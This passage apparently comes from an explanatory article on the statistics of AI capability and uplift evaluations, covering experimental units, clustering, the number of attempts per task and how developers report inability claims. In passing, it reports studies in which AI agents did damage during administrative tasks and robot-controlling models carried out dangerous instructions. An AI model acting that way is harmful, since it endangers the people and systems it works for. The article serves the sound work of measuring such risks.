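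One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting no harmful answers to about 4,400 fixed prompts would provide the same evidence if a dangerous model answered one in 1,000 of them harmfully and an acceptable model one in 2,000. The evaluator has to know both of the team's success rates, just as the ecologist has to know how often a visitor sees a snake that is present. Kaur suggests measuring the rate for dangerous models on a *positive control*, a model already known to have the capability. Few developers publish this rate.

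The mathematics also doesn't connect the test prompts to the requests a model will receive after release. Kaur notes that without an assumption linking them, zero successes in testing set no upper limit on harm in actual use.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with several steps. Evaluators sometimes test each step separately by starting an AI agent from a prepared point and running it a few times. In one such test from 2024, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. The question is how likely the agent would be to finish the whole task if it could keep trying.

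With 40 failures and no successes, the highest success rate that all four steps could share, at 97.5% confidence, is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to finish, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing is guaranteed to stay below 1% for only 10 attempts.

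The guarantee also requires that the agent's chance of passing each step in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and note that the test doesn't check it. Suppose a single skill is enough for all four steps, and the agent finds the right approach in 8.8% of campaigns. It would then finish the whole task in up to 8.8% of campaigns, not 0.006%, because its successes at the four steps would not be independent. The researchers also cite findings that step-by-step estimates can be lower than an agent's actual success rate on the complete task.

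## When is the model or a team of people the unit?

Some claims are about models or people in general, such as the claim that a new training method makes models more honest, that language models share a human bias, or that a model helps novices do dangerous work. An evaluator can't support such claims by adding tasks if every task goes to the same model or the same few people.

| Claim | Experimental unit | Results that are only subsamples |
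|---|---|---|
| This model solves this task half the time | An attempt | None |
| This model solves half the tasks in this domain | A task | Attempts at the same task |
| This training method produces better models | A training run | Tasks and attempts by one trained model |
| Language models in general behave this way | A model | Prompts, tasks and attempts given to one model |
| People do this better with a model's help | A person, or a team if people work together | Several results from one person, or the members of one team |

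A claim may need more than one kind of unit. If *r* models trained by one method all attempt the same *n* tasks, the variance of their average score is roughly

(variance between training runs)/*r* + (variance between tasks)/*n*,

plus a smaller part from individual attempts. With 10,000 tasks the second term almost vanishes, but the first stays the same.

### A thousand answers from one model

Psychologists have begun to give language models the questionnaires they give people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists errors this can lead to. In one, a researcher collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

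A thousand answers from one model all come from the same set of weights, whereas a thousand people differ in upbringing and temperament. The researcher learns a little more from the thousandth answer about how this model responds to this prompt, but nothing about how another model or a person would respond. The average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth because their errors cancel out. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, reports that language models have failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" effect because their errors are not independent in the same way.

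The narrow interval can mislead even about the one model. Lin's review describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 times to rate a statement from 1 to 5, always in the same words, and the answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.016, so the 95% interval extends 0.03 points each way. But suppose the average rating also varies between equivalent wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If she uses 20 wordings and collects 50 answers to each, the standard error is √(0.4²/20 + 0.5²/1,000), or 0.09. The interval then extends about 0.19 points each way, which makes it six times as wide with the same number of answers.

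In Lin's workflow, researchers name the experimental unit before they collect data. The unit is the model when they compare models, the prompt condition when they vary the prompts given to one model, and the session (a conversation started afresh) when they test whether a model answers consistently. The remedies are the same as in cluster-randomized trials. Lin recommends averaging the answers within each unit when the variation among them is not of interest, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the ICC, as CONSORT requires.

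A model's answers also tend to vary less than people's, so a researcher who uses them to estimate the standard deviation for a human trial will plan too small a trial. If her estimate is half the human figure, she will plan for only about a quarter of the people she needs.

None of these remedies turns a model's answers into a sample of people. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of human participants has to compare its answers with data from the people it is meant to represent, as Lin's workflow requires.

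### Comparing many models

When an evaluator claims that one particular model beats another at a kind of task, the tasks are the units. The models are the units when the claim is about kinds of model, for example that models with downloadable weights do worse than the others. An evaluator who tests three models of each kind has six units, so the difference between the two averages must exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant.

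Most comparisons include too few models for the usual large-sample tests. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review this problem in *GYROval* and report that, with 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. They cite about 50 clusters as the standard minimum for cluster-robust methods. Methods suited to trials with few clusters largely avoid these extra false positives. Lin advises researchers with fewer than about five models to describe those models and not generalize beyond them.

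Didenko and colleagues built a test of cultural values in which each question offers two defensible choices, and gave it to 20 models. They also tested 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. To measure whether the models kept their order when conditions changed, they used Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They shuffled the rankings repeatedly to see how large *W* becomes by chance, which avoided a formula that assumes many models. The order held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. A model's score on this test therefore means little without a description of the questions, though its rank among these models is fairly stable.

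Twenty models may also be fewer than 20 independent units, because models from one company often share training data and methods. If a test includes four models from each of five companies, and the ICC within a company is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the 20 models provide as much information as eight independent ones. The models also aren't a random sample of all language models, and the sample can't include next year's models. One model's name may also cover several versions. Lin cites a study that found that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions.

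### One training run per method

Training usually involves chance, such as random starting weights or a random order of examples, so a company that runs the same method twice gets two somewhat different models. If it trains one model with a new method and one with the old, it has one experimental unit per treatment, like the ecologist with two ponds.

Suppose the new method makes no difference, and that the true success rates of models trained by the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The company gives both models the same tasks and tests whether their scores differ. Suppose also that the standard error of the difference, calculated from the tasks, is 5 points with 100 tasks, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000.

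| Tasks given to both models | False positives with one training run per method |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 51% |

The test correctly detects a difference between the two models, but it is a mistake to attribute that difference to the training method, as it was to attribute the difference between the two halves of the beetle field to the treatment. With five training runs per method, the company can run a t test on ten averages, one for each trained model. The false positive rate is then 5% however many tasks the company uses, and with 10,000 tasks a difference of about 1.5 points is usually enough for significance.

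Few companies will train their largest model five times. They could train several small models by each method to estimate how much the runs vary, just as a survey of untreated ponds shows how much ponds vary. The estimate helps only if large models vary about as much as small ones. A claim that a particular model can't do something doesn't need this estimate, because it concerns only the model the company intends to release.

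### Who gets the model's help

A model that can't finish a task alone might still help a person finish it. *Uplift trials* test this by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed programmers working on their own projects. Their organization, METR (2026), later reported on a larger follow-up.

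| Trial | What the researchers assigned | People | Results per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | 153 | 1 (main outcome) |
| Zhang and colleagues, written tasks | 206 tasks, alternating within each person | 10 | At least 20 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding tasks | 47 people | 47 | Usually 1 |
| Becker and colleagues | 246 tasks | 16 | About 15 |
| METR | More than 800 tasks | 57 | About 14 |

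None of these trials randomized teams, but if people work together, the team is the unit. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to succeed. At those rates, a trial of 150 people would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the same 150 people had worked in 30 teams of five, and the teams had succeeded at the same rates, the chance would have been below 40%.

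### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Everyone had the internet, and 77 of the 153 could also use AI models. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks, so each person contributed one yes or no, however many attempts they made. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without.

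The analysis used the right unit, but the result is weak evidence that models don't help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models doubling the success rate. Very few people succeeded in either group, and the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with too few successes can give false reassurance, as can a capability test with too few tasks.

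The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks to get more out of the data. That gives 765 results, but a person who is good at one task is probably good at others. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.4, which the researchers had assumed for two of the tasks when planning the trial, the 765 results are worth about 294 independent ones. They therefore used a multilevel model with a term for each person's skill, and estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is meant to cover tasks outside the trial, so the tasks are units too, and the trial had only five, all from one workflow.

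The two groups also worked in separate spaces, so a faulty incubator in one space would have harmed only one group, a risk Hurlbert would have recognized. Randomizing people individually doesn't prevent this. When measuring the results, however, the researchers mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, mainly to keep staff from guessing who had used a model. This also meant that a badly calibrated instrument would affect both groups alike.

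### Ten people and 206 tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Novices with models got more than 17% of the tasks right, compared with about 5% for novices without them, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio.

Ten people did all the written tasks, with access to models changing from task to task. Because everyone worked under both conditions, differences in general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how much the models help each person remain. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated average benefit for novices is at least 3.2 points, even if each person answers thousands of questions.

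For their measures of how participants wrote and felt, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that can include this variation. It has a term for each person, a term for each question, and an optional term for how strongly each person responds to having AI models. If the calculation failed, they reran it without the optional term. This amounts to assuming that everyone responds equally, which overstates how much evidence the ten people provide.

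### Programmers and their own tasks

In the first METR study, 16 experienced programmers listed real jobs from their own software projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for each job whether they could use AI. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but jobs took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

Becker and colleagues calculated this interval from the 246 tasks without clustering them by programmer. That is reasonable for estimating the effect on these 16 people, because the study randomized individual tasks, as other trials randomize individual patients. The result was similar when they added a separate term for each programmer. That term accounts for some programmers being faster than others, but not for AI helping some of them more than others.

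For a claim about experienced programmers in general, the programmer is also a unit. If AI's effect varies between programmers with a standard deviation of about 20%, the interval widens to roughly 1% faster to 43% slower, which no longer excludes zero. A cruder check, counting how many programmers AI slowed, gives a similar answer. It slowed 12 of the 16, and if each had been equally likely to come out faster or slower, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that AI slowed these programmers, but only suggestive evidence that it slows others like them.

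The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI shortened the work by an estimated 18% for the first group and 4% for the second, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because some programmers declined to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, and collecting more of the kinds of tasks that programmers did submit would not correct the resulting bias.

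Some programmers also worked on one task while an AI agent handled another, which made it hard to say how long either took. METR has considered assigning each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would remove some of the selection among tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection among people and reduce the study's power. With 14 tasks per person and an ICC of 0.2, for example, 800 tasks would give about as much information as 220 independent ones.

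### One treatment for everyone

However many people a trial enrols, those with AI all get help from the same few models. If a model gives bad advice, everyone who asks may get the same bad advice, like a faulty heater connected to every tank in one treatment. In the laboratory trial, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested wrong materials for one of the tasks. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

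Participants in these trials could choose among several models, so the results depend less on the faults of any one. But the treatment is still a particular set of models at a particular time. Hong and colleagues offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and added two new ones during the trial, the second in its last week. Most programmers in the first METR study used versions of Claude from late 2024 and early 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer biology systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. A developer who wants to claim that a later model gives novices no dangerous help would need a new trial, or a reason to think it is no more helpful than the models in the old trial.

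## How should a capability test be designed and reported?

Before running the model, an evaluator makes most of the decisions that limit what a capability test can show. The table lists six steps she can borrow from ecology and medicine, with the main drawback of each.

| Step | Where it comes from | Cost in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Name the task domain | Ecology, where the inference space decides what counts as a replicate | Little work, but often a narrower claim |
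| Draw tasks from the domain | Ecology, where researchers place leaf bags at random points | A list of candidate tasks much longer than the test |
| Buy tasks before attempts | Medicine, where extra patients in each practice soon add little | Usually the largest cost, because someone has to build and check every task |
| Mix the order of the runs | Ecology, where researchers intersperse treatments | More resets of the test software |
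| Analyse by task | Both fields | No extra runs, but wider intervals |
| Correct for few tasks | Medicine, where trials with few clusters need larger differences | Wider intervals again |

### Naming the domain and drawing tasks from it

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies that test AI, advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they choose any tests, and to say what the definition leaves out. "Hacking ability" is too vague, because nobody could list the tasks that belong to it. "Exploiting a publicly known flaw in a web server, with standard tools, in under eight hours and without human help" is precise enough to use. Because this definition excludes finding new flaws, the test results can't support claims about that ability.

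Suppose public databases contain 400 such flaws from the past year, and the evaluator can build test servers for only 30. If a computer picks the 30 at random, her result applies to all 400, within its margin of error. If she picks the 30 that are quickest to set up, her result will be biased, and adding more tasks or attempts won't fix that. When she can't reproduce a chosen flaw, she should replace it with another random one and report how many she dropped, since flaws that are hard to reproduce may also be hard to exploit. The network warns that automatic grading can cause a similar bias by pushing evaluators towards skills that a machine can score easily.

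She can also divide the domain into parts and draw tasks from each, so that chance doesn't leave one out. Dividing it by subject is probably safer than dividing it by difficulty. When NIST estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question-writers' difficulty ratings, but the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models.

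Many test-makers have no list of tasks to sample from. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave 15 data-processing tasks to AI agents small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They took the tasks from a project they had worked on and did not estimate how often similar tasks arise elsewhere. They therefore treat their results as describing only these 15 tasks, which is the right fallback for an evaluator who can't sample.

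### The best number of attempts at each task

Suppose a task costs *T* to build and check, an attempt costs *A*, and the evaluator makes *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks. The test costs *n*(*T* + *KA*). If *V* is the total variance of a single result, the variance of the average score is

(*V*/*n*) × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/*K*].

With a fixed budget, the number of tasks she can afford is the budget divided by (*T* + *KA*). Putting this in place of *n* makes the variance proportional to

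[ICC + (1 − ICC)/*K*] × (*T* + *KA*),

which multiplies out to

ICC × *T* + (1 − ICC) × *A* + ICC × *A* × *K* + (1 − ICC) × *T*/*K*.

The first two terms don't depend on *K*. The third grows with each extra attempt and the fourth shrinks. Because the product of those two is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal, and setting them equal gives

*K* = √[(*T*/*A*) × (1 − ICC)/ICC].

*K* is √(100 × 0.52/0.48), or about 10, if a task costs 100 times as much as an attempt and the ICC is 0.48, the lowest value measured for AI tasks. The next table shows what $110,000 buys when a task costs $1,000, an attempt costs $10 and the average success rate is 50%.

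| Attempts at each task | Tasks she can afford | Total attempts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 106 | 318 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 30 | 84 | 2,520 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 55 | 5,500 | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 11.0 points |

The test with ten tasks has ten times as many attempts in total as the best design, but its standard error is three times as large. The best number of attempts per task is 10, but anything from 3 to 30 is nearly as good, so a rough guess at the ICC is enough. With an ICC of 0.74, the median for the programming problems described earlier, the best number drops to about 6.

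If the tasks already exist, as in a public benchmark, running a new task takes few more resources than repeating one, so the evaluator should run every task once before running any task twice. She still needs at least two attempts at some tasks to estimate the ICC. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that with only one attempt at a question, an evaluator can't distinguish the model's particular strength on it from luck.

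Li and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 attempts per task, then chose five to save money. Two sets of five attempts from the pilot agreed closely. With the pilot's ICC of 0.48, the formula gives five as the best number if a task costs about 23 times as much as an attempt.

The ratio of network cost to attempt cost can be far higher. If the five months of work on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $100,000 and an attempt costs $50, the best number is about 47 attempts per network. But with only one network, 47 attempts would leave a standard error of about 35 points for networks in general. Ten simpler networks at $10,000 each, with 15 attempts at each, would reduce it to about 11 points. This is an improvement only if the simpler networks belong to the domain the claim covers, which is doubtful when the claim is about well-defended companies.

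### Searching for rare successes

The formula minimizes the error of an average. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability may care more about whether the model ever succeeds, and that can justify many more attempts.

Suppose a model can solve 5% of the tasks in a domain, but succeeds in only 1% of its attempts at them. She wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With ten attempts per task, she needs about 625 tasks, which would cost about $690,000 at the prices above. With 100 attempts per task, she needs about 93 tasks, which would cost about $190,000. The best number of attempts per task is about ten times higher than for estimating an average, because ten attempts would usually all fail even on a task the model can sometimes solve.

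*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI agents that do research, shows how the number of attempts limits what a test can rule out. At 99% confidence, it takes 90 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5% or higher, and 459 to rule out 1% or higher. The audits used 96 attempts, which would produce at least one success only 62% of the time if the true success rate were 1%.

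An evaluator can also split her runs between breadth and depth. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measures how often AI agents do damage during administrative work. It runs 14 tasks eight times each for breadth and five tasks 16 times each for depth, plus one more test 16 or 32 times. One model did damage on three tasks, in 12, 10 and 4 of 16 runs. A single run of the third task would have missed the problem three-quarters of the time. Eight runs without damage are not much more reassuring about an individual task, since the true rate of damage could still be as high as 37%.

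If an evaluator chooses tasks for extra attempts after seeing the first results, for example tasks where the model came close, she should leave those attempts out of the average success rate because she chose the tasks based on how the model had done on them. The extra attempts still help show what the model can do at its best.

### Mixing the order of the runs

Suppose an evaluator runs all of one model's attempts on Monday and all of another's on Tuesday, when the server is overloaded. The second model will look worse, just as the fumes at one end of Hurlbert's bench harmed only the aquaria there. To avoid this, she can list every combination of model, task and attempt number, shuffle the list and run the attempts in that order.

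*AgentAudit* (2026) tested AI agents with one run for each of 45 combinations of model and task. Before these runs, the developers had to fix a bug that could make the software skip all of a model's remaining tasks after one task failed. Shuffling the list of runs would not have prevented the losses, but it would have spread them across several models.

Shuffling also helps when there is only one model. The evaluator can work in rounds, with one attempt at each task per round. If the company that hosts the model changes its software halfway through, the change affects all the tasks about equally, and she can look for it by comparing early rounds with late ones. If she finishes one task before starting the next, she can't tell the effect of the change from a difference in difficulty between tasks.

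Some faults affect one model regardless of the order in which the evaluator runs the models. *AgentAudit* also had to correct settings that GPT-5 or Anthropic's models did not accept. Other faults affect every run, such as a grader that rejects correct work. García-Carrasco and colleagues looked for such faults by giving each of their 15 graders a correct solution and at least one deliberately spoiled solution. They found several mistakes, including a grader that rejected a valid database query. They also cite a re-examination of another benchmark, which found that most of the failed tasks of one type contained errors in the benchmark itself. An evaluator who hopes to make an inability claim has the most to gain from this check, since her claim depends on the failures being real.

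### Counting the attempts that went wrong

Some attempts end without a usable result, and the success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator handles them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found an extreme case in which the model Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark's own scoring method divides by the number of readable answers, which gives a score of 100%. Dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%.

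Neither figure is a good measure of what Gemma-4 knows. The 998 answers may be unreadable only because it didn't follow the required format, so a low score wouldn't be good evidence that it lacks the ability either. The evaluator should report how many attempts she planned, how many produced a result and why she excluded any. Li and colleagues report losing 36 attempts to infrastructure failures, which is 0.5% of the total and too few to matter much.

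### Analysing a test with few tasks

Some researchers now calculate their intervals by resampling whole tasks, as Li and colleagues did. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran each agent five times on each of 15 tasks. One agent succeeded in 80% of its 75 attempts, with an interval of 63% to 93%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given an interval of about 70% to 87%. The team rejected intervals calculated from attempts because, across its results, they were typically about 1.5 times narrower than those calculated from tasks.

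Resampling tasks can still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks. One correction is to use the t distribution, as medical researchers do for trials with few clusters. With 15 tasks, a 95% interval for an average then extends 2.14 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, and with five tasks it extends 2.78.

The choice of statistical method can decide whether a result is significant. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether six AI models controlling robots would carry out instructions that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as pouring one leftover chemical into another. Each model did 11 tasks ten times in each of six settings, which ranged from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the chat to 47% in the simulator, and it rose in all 11 tasks. In this case, the difference was significant under every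 method.

The comparison between two intermediate settings was less clear. The models acted unsafely in 24% of cases when they saw a picture and answered in words, and in 32% when they had to write a plan of robot commands. Treating the 660 results in each setting as independent would have given a P value of about 0.001. When Alt resampled the 11 tasks, the interval for the difference ran from 1.1 to 14.4 points, which just excludes zero. A t interval based on the 11 task-level differences ran from −0.1 to 15.8 points, which just includes zero. Alt did not treat the difference as established.

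Alt also used a test that doesn't assume any particular distribution. If the two settings were equally dangerous, each task's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through all 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of signs and counts how many give an average difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Here 6% did, so the P value was 0.06. The number of tasks limits how small the P value can be. With 11 tasks the minimum is 2/2,048, or 0.001, but with five it is 2/32, or 0.06, so an evaluator needs at least six tasks to get a significant result from this test, even if all the differences have the same sign.

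Resampling cannot measure uncertainty when every attempt fails, because resampling a set of zeros produces only zeros. In some of their tests, Li and colleagues gave the agents no instructions for the office software. Three of the models, working through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools, then failed every attempt at the 20 tasks that measured success, and the interval for each was 0% to 0%. Treating the 20 tasks as the sample gives an upper limit of 14%, but even that applies only to this test set-up. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17% of the time without instructions when it worked through Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. In OpenClaw it succeeded 63% of the time once it had guides to the software and a list of general rules. Li and colleagues had refined those instructions on the same tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones, but the zero clearly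 reflected the test set-up as much as the model.

### What official guidance recommends

The NIST report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and advises evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating, along with the statistical model they used and its assumptions.

NIST compares three ways to calculate an interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This interval is valid for the wider population of questions, and running each question more times makes the estimate more precise. The interval is too wide for the benchmark alone. A method that separates variation between questions from variation between runs avoids this problem.

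The third way is a generalized linear mixed model, a multilevel model for results that are either right or wrong. In this model, the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and difficulties are assumed to follow a particular distribution. Using data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that this method gave narrower intervals for the wider population while remaining correct. They recommend it especially when a benchmark is not very large or when evaluators compare many AI models, according to Future Ethics' summary of the report, *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*.

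The method is less attractive for a test of one model on ten hand-built tasks. Ten results are too few to check whether task difficulties follow the assumed distribution, and if the model never succeeds, the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Counting tasks is safer in this case.

The international network's guidance is broader but less specific about numbers. The network advises evaluators to use varied questions, calculate whether a benchmark has enough of them to detect the differences of interest, and balance the number of questions and runs against the budget, but it gives no formula for that balance. It also did not cover several subjects, including the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, although it says its practices apply to many agent tests. Evaluators most need statistical advice for agent tests because these usually have the fewest tasks. NIST's *Towards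 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments until the end of March 2026 on a separate draft guide to running benchmarks.

### What developers report

In October 2026, Singh's *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* audited how AI developers had reported finding little or no dangerous behaviour or ability. It looked for one such claim from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three developers had given counts. The last column of the table adds the upper limit that each count implies for the share of the domain's tasks the model could solve, if the tasks were independent random draws.

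| Model | Result | Tasks | Attempts at each task | 95% upper limit, counting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | No success in 10 attempts | 1 | 10 | 95% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks solved | 4 | 30 | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges solved | 13 | 5 to 30 | 21% |

The three zeros have different units. OpenAI counted successful attempts, while Anthropic and Google counted tasks solved in at least one attempt. None of the three developers could rule out, from the counts alone, that its model would solve one task in five. This doesn't show that the developers were wrong about their models, since they also had other evidence.

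Four other developers (Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft) gave no denominator in the claim that Singh selected. Microsoft reported a rate of 0% for answers related to self-harm, which could mean no such answers or, after rounding, four in a thousand. Singh found no suitable claim for the eighth developer, Mistral, in 50 news posts. The audit used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common these habits are. A developer that left out the denominator there may have given it elsewhere.

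CONSORT, the checklist for medical trials, has an extension for reporting the kind of information that was missing. Its items on clusters are easy to adapt to capability tests.

| What CONSORT asks for in a cluster-randomized trial | What an evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| The design, named in the title | Whether the claim is about these tasks or a wider domain |
| The reason for randomizing groups | How she chose the tasks, and from what list |
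| How clustering affected the sample size | Why she used this number of tasks and attempts |
| How the analysis allowed for clustering | Whether she counted attempts or tasks, and how she calculated the interval |
| The number of clusters randomized and lost | The tasks and attempts she planned, ran and excluded |
| The ICC | The ICC of attempts at the same task |

The three claims with counts satisfy part of the fifth item. The four without denominators don't, at least where Singh looked.

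The same question about units applies to the many claims in developers' newer documents that a model is strong. Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says they have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models the company had released. It also says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reports. To judge whether that lead would hold on new tasks, a reader needs the number of tasks in each test and an interval for the difference between the two models, calculated task by task.

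### Reporting a test with one or two tasks

Some domains are so expensive to test that an evaluator can afford only one or two tasks. She should call such a test a case study and give no interval for the domain. With one task, she has no information about how much results vary between tasks. With two, a 95% t interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way. If the model solves one task 20% of the time and the other 60%, the average is 40% and the standard error is 20 points, so the interval would extend 254 points each way.

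She can still give an interval for each task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy network imply a success rate of at least 78% there, with 95% confidence, provided the attempts were independent. An accurate summary might read:

"In a case study of one simulated company network, the model broke in on 12 of 12 attempts under the conditions described. This result does not estimate how many other networks it could break into."

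A run of failures needs more careful wording, because readers may take it for an inability claim:

"In a case study of one task, the model failed all 100 attempts. With the tools and limits described, its success rate on this task is probably below 3%. This is not evidence that it would fail at other tasks of this kind."

With two tasks, the evaluator should give the two results separately, because an average would suggest that they represent something wider.

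A developer that still wants to base an inability claim on a single task could best argue that the task is easier than anything in the dangerous domain, so a model unable to do it could not do the rest. Experts can judge whether this is true, but repeating the task can't show it. The developer should therefore present the claim as a judgement, give the reasons for it and leave out the confidence level, much as Oksanen advised ecologists to do with their "experimental events".
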